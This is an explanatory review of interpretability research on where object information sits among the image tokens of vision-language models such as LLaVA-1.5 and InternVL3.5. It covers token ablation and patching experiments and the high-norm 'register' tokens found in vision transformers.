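# Where object information sits among the image tokens of a vision-language model

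## How an image becomes a row of tokens, and what it means for information to be local

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text and produces text, such as a caption, the answer to a question or the coordinates of a box around an object. Most open models combine a vision encoder with a language model. The encoder turns small patches of the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and the language model processes these vectors as a row of image tokens, together with the input text. Each image token comes from a known place in the picture, so researchers can test whether the information about an object sits in the tokens that cover it (its object tokens), in other tokens as well, or in a few background tokens. Where this information sits affects methods that trace a model's words back to a region of the picture, or that flag objects the model mentions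 but the picture does not contain.

### The pipeline in LLaVA-1.5

Much of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, an open model with a simple design. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model, which uses a small network called the projector to connect the image half of CLIP to Vicuna, a language model tuned for conversation. CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions.

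The encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels, cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and returns one vector for each of the 576 patches. CLIP also computes a "class" vector for the whole image, but LLaVA leaves it out. The projector then maps each patch vector to the length of the language model's word vectors. The projector was a single matrix in the original LLaVA (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023), while LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers with a nonlinear function between them. Both versions process each vector separately, so information can move between patches only in the encoder, before the projector, or in the language model, after it.

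The encoder and the language model are both deep. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) gives 24 layers for the encoder and 32 for the language model, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language model contains more than 95% of the parameters of LLaVA-1.5 7B.

### Where information can leave its patch

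The encoder and the language model are both transformers, and a transformer layer updates every token in two steps. An attention step gathers content from other tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms what the token itself holds. The layer adds both results to the vector it started from:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

A token's residual stream is the running sum it carries from layer to layer. Layers add to this sum rather than overwrite it, so content from the original patch can survive to the end, although later additions can cancel or outweigh it.

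Attention transfers content between tokens by matching queries to keys. The model computes a query vector qᵢ for the token i that receives content, and a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ for each token j that might supply it. Token j gets a weight proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where d is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights sum to one, and token i receives the weighted sum of the values. "Token i reads token j" is shorthand for this transfer.

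In every layer of CLIP's encoder, each patch can attend to every other patch. By the last layer, the vector for a patch on a dog's ear may contain information about the whole dog, the lawn, or the far corner of the picture, and the vector for a lawn patch may contain information about the dog. A token's position in the grid therefore identifies the patch it started from but not the information it holds. A few background patches also come out of the encoder with vectors of abnormally large norm, or length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). One of the two expectations described at the end of this section is based on these high-norm tokens.

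The language model is more restrictive. It inherits from text generation a causal mask, a rule that lets a token read only itself and the tokens before it. An image has no before and after, so the pipeline imposes an order: left to right along the top row, then the next row, and so on (raster order). Counting from zero, the token at row r and column c has the index

i = 24r + c

The token at row 10, column 5 is number 24 × 10 + 5 = 245, and the one directly below it is number 269. Token 269 can attend to token 245, but not the reverse. The top-left token has no image tokens before it, while the bottom-right one, number 575, can attend to the entire image. Inside the language model, the tokens of an object near the top of a picture can therefore use little information from its surroundings, while those of an object near the bottom can use a good deal. Distance in the row also differs from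 distance in the picture. Vertical neighbours are 24 places apart, while tokens 23 and 24 are adjacent in the row but come from opposite edges of the picture.

In the standard prompt the question comes after the image, so the mask also prevents the question from influencing the image tokens, as Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) point out in *From Drop-off to Recovery*. At layer 20, for example, the tokens on the dog hold the same information whether the question is about the dog or the weather. Any selection of what is relevant to the question has to happen where the later text tokens attend to the image tokens.

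Some models drop the causal rule for images. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) calls the rule an artificial restriction, since image tokens have no order in time, and removes it so that they can attend to each other in both directions. Google's Gemma 3 also allows this within each image, whereas Alibaba's Qwen3-VL remains causal, according to the model code examined in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026). So a finding about how content moves between image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 may not hold for Gemma 3.

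### InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL

In LLaVA-1.5, each patch gives one token. Newer models merge patches, and some present the same object more than once. InternVL3.5 (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) computes 1,024 encoder vectors for a 448 × 448 pixel square and compresses them to 256 before they reach the language model. Each token stands for a two-by-two block of patches, 28 pixels wide. A faster variant, InternVL3.5-Flash, can reduce this to 64 tokens for parts of the image with little content.

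InternVL3.5 also cuts a large picture into several such squares, or tiles, and adds a thumbnail of the whole. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) caps the number of tiles at six, so a picture yields up to seven grids of 16 by 16 tokens, or 1,792 tokens in total. The encoder processes each grid separately, so no information can pass between tiles, or between a tile and the thumbnail, until the language model. A dog in such a picture has object tokens in the thumbnail and in at least one tile. An experiment that removes only one of these sets leaves a second view of the dog intact.

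Qwen2.5-VL, another of Alibaba's open models, takes images at close to their own size. It too merges four neighbouring patches into one token, so a 336 by 336 pixel image would give 144 tokens, compared with 576 in LLaVA-1.5. Its encoder also restricts mixing between patches. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder with 32 layers, of which only four let every patch attend to every other, so content can cross the whole picture only in those four. In the other 28, a patch attends only within a window of at most eight by eight patches.

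The models also differ in how they mark position. LLaVA-1.5's encoder adds a learned vector to each patch, one for each place in the grid. These vectors form a one-dimensional list, but they can encode rows and columns because in an image of fixed size each index always refers to the same place in the grid, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*. Qwen2.5-VL uses a two-dimensional rotary code. Its encoder rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on the patch's row and column, so the match between two patches depends on their horizontal and vertical displacement. Its language model then gives every token three position numbers, for time, height and width. In a still image the time number is constant and the other two follow the grid. Under this scheme, tokens 245 and 269 of the LLaVA example would be one step apart in height, whereas LLaVA's language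 model places them 24 steps apart.

Position can therefore affect an answer in several ways. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the content of the patches, the encoder's position code, and the position numbers and order of the tokens in the language model. Flipping a picture changes all of these together, so they edit the position codes separately, without changing the pixels.

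### Three senses of "the information is here"

Suppose a picture shows a dog on a lawn, and the encoder has copied something about the dog into one lawn token. A classifier could read "dog" off that token, but deleting it would probably not change the model's answer, because the tokens on the dog still carry the same content. Whether the information about the dog is local depends on the definition of "local", and at least three are in use. Information can count as local to a token if someone can decode it from that token, if the model's answer fails without the token, or if moving the token's content into another run changes the answer there. Each definition is tested with its own tools, and each tool leaves some questions unanswered.

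The standard tool for decoding is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors while the model stays frozen. Wu and colleagues, for instance, trained a separate probe for each layer to assign each patch to a class such as floor, wall or sky. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the language model's own output step to an intermediate vector and returns the word closest to that vector.

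Neither a probe nor the logit lens shows that the model uses the information detected. A probe may detect information that no later layer uses, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists this gap among the common ones in the field. A probe that succeeds at one token may also succeed at fifty others, so testing whether information is local requires running the probe over the whole grid. The projector's output is all that the language model receives of the picture, yet Neo and colleagues note that it means nothing when decoded through the vocabulary. When the logit lens finds nothing meaningful, the content may therefore still be present in a form that does not resemble words.

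To test whether an answer fails without certain tokens, researchers mostly use mean ablation, in which they replace those tokens with an average image token and ask the question again. Neo and colleagues computed their average over 50,000 ImageNet pictures and inserted it after the projector, before the first language-model layer. They chose an average because image tokens have much larger norms than text tokens, and a vector of zeros would be unlike anything the model normally receives. The encoder has already mixed information between tokens by this point, so the ablation tests where the encoder left the information, and any copies in other tokens remain.

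If the answer survives an ablation, there may be a second copy of the information. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare this to an OR gate. When either of two components is enough, removing one has no effect, so an experimenter who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Components that normally do nothing can also become active when another is damaged. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, making an important component look much less important than it was. If the answer fails, the ablated tokens may have held the dog's identity, but they might instead have supplied context, or the block of identical average vectors that replaced them might have disturbed the model. For this reason, the usual control is to ablate the same number of tokens at random.

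Attention knockout is a narrower test of need. It leaves the tokens in place but stops chosen tokens from attending to them, in some or all layers, by setting the attention scores to minus infinity so that the weights become zero, as the causal mask does. A knockout can show, for example, that the final token needs to attend to the object tokens in the middle layers. If the knockout has no effect, the information may have reached the final token through another token or before the blocked layers.

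Testing the third sense requires activation patching, which copies internal vectors from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, we can run the model on a picture of a dog and on the same picture with a cat in its place, then copy the tokens on the cat into the run on the dog. If the answer changes to "cat", the copied tokens caused the change. Of the three kinds of evidence, this comes closest to the ordinary meaning of information being somewhere, because the answer changes to a specific new one rather than just becoming wrong. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a patching experiment in which image tokens and text tokens carried conflicting information. With the text tokens patched in every layer, the model still named the object that the image tokens showed, on all the synthetic pictures and 97% of the natural ones. A patching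 result applies to a particular layer as well as a particular place. In the same paper, patching the image tokens stopped affecting answers about spatial relations after the intermediate layers, by which time the text tokens had taken over the information.

Patching cannot reveal information that the two inputs share. The dog-and-cat experiment finds the tokens that carry "dog" as opposed to "cat" but misses those that carry "animal on a lawn". It also shows that the patched tokens are sufficient to change the answer, but not that they are the only ones that could. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on the inner workings of models and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported.

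*Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) reports that the tokens with strong effects often lie outside the target region, which seems to count against locality. The paper uses causal tracing, a form of patching that corrupts the input and then restores individual vectors from the clean run. The result could mean that the encoder copies information about the object into the background tokens, but it could equally mean that the background supplies context from which the model guesses the object. Restoring tokens does not by itself distinguish these explanations.

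### The two expectations of 2024

Before anyone had run ablations on LLaVA's image tokens, there were reasonable grounds for guessing that an object's content stays at the object's location and for guessing the opposite, and Neo and colleagues present both. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph and Nanda, 2024) supports the first guess. It scored the individual patch vectors of a vision transformer against its class labels and found that, in the late layers, the patches on an object tended to match that object's class. The scores formed a rough outline of the object, although nobody had trained the network to produce one. But that network was a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, whereas CLIP learns by comparing a whole picture with a whole caption, which doesn't directly reward a patch for keeping its own content.

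The competing hypothesis was that the language model relies on a few background tokens that summarize the image. Timothée Darcet and colleagues had found high-norm tokens in several vision transformers, including a version of CLIP. These tokens were on background patches and appeared to encode features of the whole image. If the encoder had already stored a summary in a few of the 576 image tokens, the language model might well learn to use those and make little use of the rest.

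Mean ablation, which replaces tokens with an average, can test whether information about an object stays in the tokens covering it or is summarized in the high-norm tokens. If it stays in place, replacing the dozen or so tokens on a small object should make the model miss the object, and replacing the high-norm tokens should have little effect. If the model relies on a summary, the results should be reversed.

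## What is lost when an object's tokens are removed

Neo and colleagues ran this test on LLaVA-1.5 in October 2024 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2025. They selected simple pictures with one small target object from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined and named the objects. The target covers 1,000 to 2,000 square pixels, which they estimate is about 2 to 4% of the picture. Each picture has fewer than four annotated objects and only one of the target's kind. If a picture had two dogs, the model could still answer "dog" after losing the tokens of one.

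A model can also name an object from context alone. It may report a keyboard, for example, because a desk with a monitor usually has one. To exclude such cases, Neo and colleagues covered each target object with noise in the image itself and kept only the 4,318 images where the model identified the object before masking but not after.

They then replaced a chosen set of image tokens with the average image token and questioned the model in three ways:

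- They asked for a description and checked whether it still contained the target's exact name.
- They asked whether the object was in the image and checked whether "Yes" had become "No".
- For 100 hand-picked pictures they asked an open question such as "What is on the bed?", began the answer with "It is a", and looked at the next token. They avoided objects that the question itself gives away, such as a pillow.

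Each score is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

Neo and colleagues used integrated gradients as a harder comparison than random tokens. This method scores each token by its influence on the model's output. It moves the input in 50 small steps from a neutral starting point to the real input and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. They computed the scores for the answer "Yes" and replaced the highest-scoring tokens, wherever they were in the image.

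| Tokens replaced in LLaVA-1.5 | Number of tokens | Descriptions spoiled | Yes/no answers spoiled | Open answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object tokens | 12.6 on average | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object tokens and one ring | 33.4 on average | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object tokens and two rings | 60 on average | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Highest gradient scores | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
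| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 250 | 24.4% | 0% | 16.7% |

Neo and colleagues' percentages only make sense as losses, where a higher number means a greater impact, although their caption states the opposite. Read the caption's way, removing 40 random tokens would matter more than removing the object's tokens. The drop of "over 70%" in their abstract comes from removing the object tokens together with one ring of tokens around them. Removing the object tokens alone causes a loss in a third of the descriptions, and removing the high-norm tokens causes a loss of 5% or less in any format.

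The LLaVA-1.5 figures seem to rest on far fewer than 4,318 pictures. Apart from the random rows, every loss on descriptions and yes/no questions is a whole number of 39ths. For example, 33.33% is 13 out of 39, and 71.79% is 28 out of 39. The losses on open questions are whole numbers of 90ths. With 39 pictures, the 95% confidence interval is about 21 to 49% when only the object tokens are removed and about 56 to 83% when the ring is removed too, so the ring's effect holds up even with this few pictures. The comparison with gradient-selected tokens is weaker, since the loss on yes/no questions is 20 pictures with the ring and 14 with gradient-selected tokens.

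The numbers are firmer for LLaVA-Phi, a related model with a smaller language model. Its percentages of lost yes/no answers are consistent with a total of 488 pictures. Replacing the object tokens and one ring of tokens around them makes 86.5% of those answers wrong, compared with 26.6% for 40 tokens selected by gradient and none for 40 random tokens.

### A larger repetition, with bounding boxes

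Schaumlöffel and colleagues presented a larger version of the experiment at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026. It covers LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-1.5 13B and InternVL3.5-8B, and it tests whether the models can name the object and draw a box around it.

They checked against guessing differently, by erasing each object with LaMa, a program that fills a hole in a picture with plausible background. The model then received an ordinary-looking photograph without the object. They kept only the objects that all three models identified in the original and missed in the filled-in version, which left 2,248 objects in 1,720 pictures. The objects are also larger than before. They could take up anywhere from 0.4 to 60% of the picture, and on average they cover 8% of LLaVA's tokens.

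For naming, the models had to list all objects in the picture, choosing from COCO's categories. Schaumlöffel and colleagues preferred a list because yes/no questions produce more false alarms. When the object was absent, the three models answered "yes" in 56 to 70% of cases but listed it in only 27 to 45%. A bias towards "yes" may also explain why yes/no answers were the hardest to make wrong in the earlier experiment, although the noise check should have removed the worst cases.

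Localization is measured by the intersection over union of the model's box and the true one, which is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The score is the average success rate at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each table cell gives localization first and naming second.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% / 58.1% | 47.0% / 65.3% | 72.6% / 83.3% |
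| Object's interior only | 31.7% / 55.3% | 43.7% / 65.5% | 72.4% / 81.9% |
| All object tokens | 5.9% / 19.4% | 7.4% / 31.4% | 11.3% / 33.2% |
| Object tokens and one ring | 0.7% / 11.3% | 0.6% / 15.1% | 3.8% / 23.7% |
| Random (8% of tokens for LLaVA, 16% for InternVL) | 35.1% / 56.6% | 45.3% / 63.9% | 70.5% / 83.0% |

The starting values are well below 100%, even though the filter was supposed to keep only objects that every model could identify. Filtering and scoring probably used different questions. The contrast between the rows doesn't depend on this. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, naming accuracy is 54.8% after replacing a random 48% of all image tokens, but 19.4% after replacing the 8% on the object.

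Replacing gradient-selected tokens harms localization nearly as much as replacing the object tokens, but it harms naming less. When 8% of the tokens are replaced by gradient score, LLaVA-1.5 13B falls to 13.1% on localization, close to the 7.4% for the object tokens, but only to 49.2% on naming. Many of the selected tokens presumably lie on the object. If so, the weaker effect on naming is consistent with the object's tokens partly duplicating one another, so that a scattered selection leaves enough of them intact.

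Repeating the experiment on Pascal VOC, another collection of annotated photographs, gives the same ordering, with a larger share of objects still named. After losing the object tokens, LLaVA-1.5 13B still names 54.8% of the objects (down from 83.0%) and InternVL3.5-8B names 52.9% (down from 97.1%). Pascal VOC has 20 categories and COCO has 80, so a guess is more likely to be right on Pascal VOC, which may explain part of the difference. Any claim that identity is local must still account for these two models naming about half of the objects without the tokens that cover them.

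### The interior is largely dispensable

Replacing an object's interior tokens while keeping its outermost layer lowers performance very little. This is unsurprising for boxes, since the remaining tokens still mark how far the object extends. Naming the object is a better test, and on it LLaVA-1.5 7B loses 2.8 points, InternVL3.5-8B loses 1.4, and LLaVA-1.5 13B loses nothing. The outer tokens must therefore hold enough information to identify the object, either because their patches show enough of it or because the encoder has added information from the interior to them.

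Small objects pull the average loss towards zero. An object two tokens wide has no interior, so the procedure replaces nothing and the answer cannot change. Objects at the lower size limit, 0.4% of the picture, cover an area of only about 2.3 LLaVA tokens.

A later experiment by Liu and colleagues partly addresses this objection. They used photographs of two household objects and asked for a box around each. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the interior made up more than half of the target object's tokens on average, yet replacing it barely changed localization, which was 84.5% before and 84.6% after. Replacing all the object's tokens lowered localization to 19.6%, and also replacing the ring of tokens around the object lowered it to 2.6%. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, replacing the interior lowered localization from 29.9% to 23.5% for one object and from 39.0% to 31.4% for the other. So the outer layer of an object's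 tokens seems to be enough to place a box in Qwen2.5-VL, but not quite enough in LLaVA-1.5 13B.

The second object in the same pictures provides a fairer control than random tokens. Random tokens are scattered over the grid, where intact neighbours can make up for each one, whereas an object's tokens form a solid block. In Qwen2.5-VL, replacing the first object's tokens left the score for the box around the second almost unchanged (86.6 to 86.3%). Replacing the second object's tokens cut its own score from 86.6 to 25.6% and left the first object's at 84.3%. The damage therefore comes from losing that particular object's tokens, since replacing a block of similar size elsewhere does not cause it.

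### Why one ring makes such a difference

In the 2024 experiment a single ring more than doubled the loss on descriptions. Part of the reason is arithmetic. An object 3 tokens high and 4 wide has 12 tokens. A ring adds one row above, one below and one column on each side:

- object alone: 3 × 4 = 12
- with one ring: 5 × 6 = 30
- with two rings: 7 × 8 = 56

These numbers are close to the averages that Neo and colleagues report (12.6, 33.4 and 60). For an object this small, the ring makes up most of the "object with one ring". Removing 60 random tokens spoils only 7.3% of the descriptions, so the number of extra tokens does not explain the damage. The ring must hold something that matters for this object, and there are at least three ways it could.

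Rounding may affect what is lost when an object's tokens are removed. Objects do not follow the patch grid, so an experimenter has to decide whether to count patches that the object only partly fills. Suppose an object is 40 pixels square, and its left and top edges each sit 5 pixels past a patch boundary. If patches are 14 pixels square, the object touches a 4-by-4 block of patches but completely fills only the 2-by-2 block in the middle. Counting every patch it touches gives 16 object tokens, while counting only full patches gives 4.

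Neo and colleagues chose the patches that "originally contained that object", which leaves unclear whether they included patches that the object only partly fills. Schaumlöffel and colleagues took every token that overlaps the object's outline by at least one pixel. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CircuitProbe*, repeated the ablation on video models and took only patches that lie fully inside the object's bounding box. If Neo and colleagues left out partly filled patches, their ring around the object would have contained pieces of it. Under the any-pixel rule, the ring contains no pieces of the object, apart from errors in the outline, so partly filled patches can't explain why removing the ring still reduced naming in LLaVA-1.5 7B from 19.4 to 11.3% and localization from 5.9 to 0.7%.

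The size of the object probably matters more than the rule. In the 2024 experiment, adding the ring multiplied the number of replaced tokens by about 2.7 and raised the loss on descriptions from 33 to 72%. In Schaumlöffel and colleagues' experiment, it multiplied the number by about 1.75, and LLaVA-1.5 7B lost 81% of its correct namings instead of 67%. In LLaVA-NeXT-Video, one of the video models, it multiplied the number by about 1.3 and raised the loss on open questions from 82.7 to 87.5%. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differ, but the ring raises the loss less when it is small relative to the object.

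The encoder can also write object content into neighbouring tokens. *LoCo* (2026) identifies attention in CLIP's last block as a major source of this mixing, and reports that the block's later steps spread content from the whole picture further into the patch vectors. LLaVA-1.5 avoids this source because it takes its vectors from the layer before that block, but patches also attend to each other in the earlier layers. For layout at least, *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* reports that the encoder's signal extends beyond the objects into the surrounding background.

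The third possibility is that the removed tokens carry context. The tokens around a fork show a plate and a napkin, and removing them takes away the model's best clues for guessing the object. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (2021), which predates the current generation of models, raised this concern about a similar experiment. It removed the image region that matched a phrase, had the model predict the missing words, and noted that the model could still use the region's surroundings.

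Context does not seem to be the whole explanation, because both COCO experiments kept only objects that the model missed when it had the background but not the object. Two thirds of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions still included the object after its tokens were removed, so the remaining tokens seem to hold some information about the object itself. That information would have to come from patches that the object only partly fills or from the encoder mixing information between patches.

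That inference has a gap, because a filled-in photograph shows the model an empty patch of table, which is evidence that no fork is there. Average tokens give no such evidence, so the model may be more willing to guess the missing object. Activation patching could distinguish guessing from the use of information in the ring, by copying only the ring's tokens from the run on the original picture into the run on the filled-in one. Both pictures have the same background, and under the any-pixel rule the ring contains no part of the object, so if the model then named the object, the encoder must have put the information in the ring's tokens.

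### Two copies of the object in InternVL3.5

The figures for InternVL3.5 in the table above come from replacing the object's tokens in both the thumbnail and the high-resolution tiles. Schaumlöffel and colleagues also replaced them in the thumbnail alone and in the tiles alone.

| Object tokens replaced in | Loss in localization | Loss in naming |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles only | 9.7 points | 6.6 points |
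| Thumbnail only | 36.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Both | 61.4 points | 50.1 points |

For boxes, the thumbnail clearly matters more than the tiles. A plausible reason is that the thumbnail shows the whole scene in one grid, so a position in the grid corresponds directly to a position in the picture, whereas a position in a tile has to be combined with the tile's own position. The ablation does not test this explanation.

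Removing an object's tokens from either the thumbnail or the tiles lowers naming performance by less than 10 points, while removing them from both lowers it by 50, about three times the sum of the separate losses. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the two views as synergistic rather than redundant. This is reasonable for localization, since the tiles cannot make up for the thumbnail. For naming, the results look like ordinary redundancy, since either view is usually enough.

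With the thumbnail intact, adding a ring to the replaced tokens in the tiles barely changes localization (63.2%, against 62.9% without the ring). When the object's tokens are replaced in both the tiles and the thumbnail, adding the ring lowers localization from 11.3% to 3.8%.

These averages combine very different results for small and large objects. For objects under 32 by 32 pixels, Schaumlöffel and colleagues report that localization drops by 64.8% without the object's thumbnail tokens and by 54.3% without its tile tokens, so the model needs both views. For objects over 96 by 96 pixels, localization drops by 26.1% without the thumbnail tokens but improves by 6.5% without the tile tokens. The fine detail in the tiles may be unnecessary for locating a large object, or may even make it harder to place a single box around it.

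### What replacement at the input leaves open

These experiments all intervene at the language model's input, so they cannot show whether an object's information stays in the same tokens through the model's later layers. If the information moved into other image tokens or the question's tokens by layer 10, the ablation would give the same result, because it removes the information before it can move.

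Some evidence suggests that object information does leave the object tokens. On the open questions, Neo and colleagues also left the object tokens and their ring in place but blocked the final token, from which the model predicts its answer, from attending to them in any layer. LLaVA-1.5 kept 67% of its correct answers, compared with only 13% when they replaced the same tokens at the input. Much of the information must therefore reach the final token through other tokens, though this comparison doesn't show which ones.

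The block of identical average vectors might also disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the object. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this in their video models by putting the language model's own vector for the object's name, such as "towel", into every emptied position. Accuracy on open questions, which had fallen to 17.3%, rose to 82.9%, and a wrong name made the answers worse. So a block of identical vectors does not by itself prevent a correct answer. However, the inserted word is also the answer to the question, so the model may have just repeated it. The experiment shows that the language model uses the vectors at these positions, but leaves open whether the original image tokens carried the name in a similar form.

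The block of average tokens may also mark where the object was. Because the block has the object's outline, a model that treated it as the missing object could draw the right box without any information about what had been there. This can't happen often in LLaVA-1.5 7B, whose localization score falls to 5.9%, but it could happen more often in Qwen2.5-VL, which still scores 19.6%. The block could matter more for questions that need only a rough position. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL where two objects were relative to each other, replacing all of the first object's tokens lowered accuracy only from 96.1% to 94.8%. One possible reason is that the block still showed which side of the picture the object had been on.

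## Background tokens that hold a summary of the whole image

When Neo and colleagues replaced an object's tokens and the ring of tokens around them, LLaVA-1.5 usually missed the object, even though the high-norm background tokens stayed in place. It is still reasonable to think that those background tokens hold a summary of the image. The idea comes from experiments on vision encoders alone, which give fairly strong evidence for it.

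### High-norm tokens and trained registers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigates a problem with DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on unlabelled photographs. Its predecessor, DINO, outlined objects cleanly enough for an algorithm called LOST to find them without supervision. DINOv2 did well at segmentation and depth estimation, but LOST worked poorly with it, and its attention maps had bright spots scattered over plain background.

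The spots were tokens with about ten times the usual norm. In the largest DINOv2 model, most norms lay between 0 and 100 and a small separate group lay higher, so Darcet and colleagues set the cutoff at 150, which selected 2.37% of tokens. The norms of these tokens separated from the rest around layer 15 of 40. The tokens appeared only after a third of the training run, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. Their patches closely resembled neighboring patches, so the encoder could overwrite them without losing much information about the image.

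Linear probes gave some idea of what the tokens contained. Given a single ordinary token, a probe found its exact place in the grid 41.7% of the time and missed by 0.8 patches on average. For a high-norm token the figures were 22.8% and 5.1 patches. The pixels of the patch were also harder to reconstruct from a high-norm token. For the content of the whole picture the order was reversed:

| What the probe had to identify | One ordinary token | One high-norm token | Class token |
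|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Species of bird | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |

On ImageNet the advantage is only three points. A random ordinary token, which may well lie on background, is enough to identify the correct class out of 1,000 two times out of three, so ordinary DINOv2 tokens also hold a good deal of information about the whole image. The gap is far larger for aircraft, cars and birds, presumably because telling two airliners apart requires details from several places, and few single patches contain them all.

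Darcet and colleagues concluded that large encoders reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image. If so, an encoder with other storage should not reuse its patches this way. They therefore trained encoders with a few extra tokens, called trained registers, which start from learned values, take part in every layer and are discarded at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared from DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DeiT-III (an encoder trained on ImageNet labels). One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but the researchers chose to use four.

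Whether registers helped find objects depended on the encoder. With registers, LOST's success rate on Pascal VOC 2007 rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% for OpenCLIP, the closest of the three encoders to LLaVA's. Registers have since become a normal part of new designs, and *ViT-5* (2026) includes four in every model size.

### A handful of neurons sets where they appear

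Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms to individual neurons, which are units in the hidden layer of a feed-forward step. When a neuron is active on a token, it adds a vector in a fixed direction to that token's residual stream, and a very active neuron can make the token's norm very high.

In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the norms jump after the feed-forward step of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer are consistently very active on the patch with the highest norm, and their activation maps match the high-norm positions almost exactly. Jiang and colleagues call such neurons register neurons. To find them automatically, they averaged each neuron's activation over the high-norm positions in a set of images, then kept the ten neurons with the highest averages from the layers before the jump.

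They then edited these neurons while the encoder was running. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention both moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. The same edit on randomly chosen neurons had no effect. DINOv2 ViT-L/14 has a similar set of fewer than 25 neurons in layer 17.

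This can be used to move the high norms off the image tokens and onto a blank extra token, which then functions like a trained register without any retraining. In DINOv2 ViT-L/14, a probe on that extra token reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as a probe on an original high-norm token. A probe on the class token reached 85.6%, and one on a patch in the middle of the image reached 73.3%. The central patch is a fairly demanding comparison, since ImageNet photographs usually have their subject near the middle.

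The edit also shows that a patch loses its own content when it becomes a high-norm token. Text in an image easily misleads CLIP, which may classify a picture of a dog as pizza if the word "pizza" is written on the dog. On about 1,000 photographs with misleading text, the text misled CLIP 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches with the text, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text (7.6%).

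Setting the register neurons to zero, without moving their activity elsewhere, reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures from class names alone by about 20%. So the encoder depends on these tokens, but it may not use them to store facts about the picture. Jiang and colleagues note that an extra bias term in the attention step can take over their function. They also combined the four trained registers of a DINOv2 model into one artificial token by keeping the largest entry in each dimension, and this token reproduced most of the registers' effect on the other tokens (cosine similarity 0.83). Much of a register's effect may come from a few very large entries that hardly vary with the image.

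### Which encoders have them, and what they hold

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the original experiments on a wider range of encoders. Size turned out to be a poor guide. Small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III have high-norm tokens, and OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. The original DINO has none, and neither do the two smaller DINOv2 models they examined. In the three standard vision transformers with such tokens that they probed, the ImageNet results support the summary hypothesis:

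| Encoder | Ordinary token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G (largest) | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| DINOv2-S (no true high-norm tokens) | 55.6% | 57.0% | 74.8% |

Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the tokens with the top 2% of norms in each model as high-norm, whether or not they form a separate group, so the table can include DINOv2-S. It serves as a control, and the difference for it is indeed small.

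The loss of local information is less consistent. In DINOv2-G the gap is wider than in the original experiment, with position predicted correctly for 45.5% of ordinary tokens and 7.6% of high-norm tokens. In OpenCLIP-B the exact position is predicted correctly slightly more often for high-norm tokens (8.2% against 6.8%), but the average error is larger. Both percentages are so low that there was little position information to lose. PVT and Swin, two encoders that process images at several resolutions, fit the pattern even less well. PVT's high-norm tokens are worse than ordinary ones for ImageNet classification, but their position is always predicted correctly.

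Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguish high norm from high attention. In DINOv2-L, they found patches that attract the class token's attention but don't have an unusual norm in the last layer. The choice of layer may explain this. Jiang and colleagues found that norms in DINOv2-L fall in the last layer, which makes the high-norm tokens hard to recognise there, so they identified them one layer earlier.

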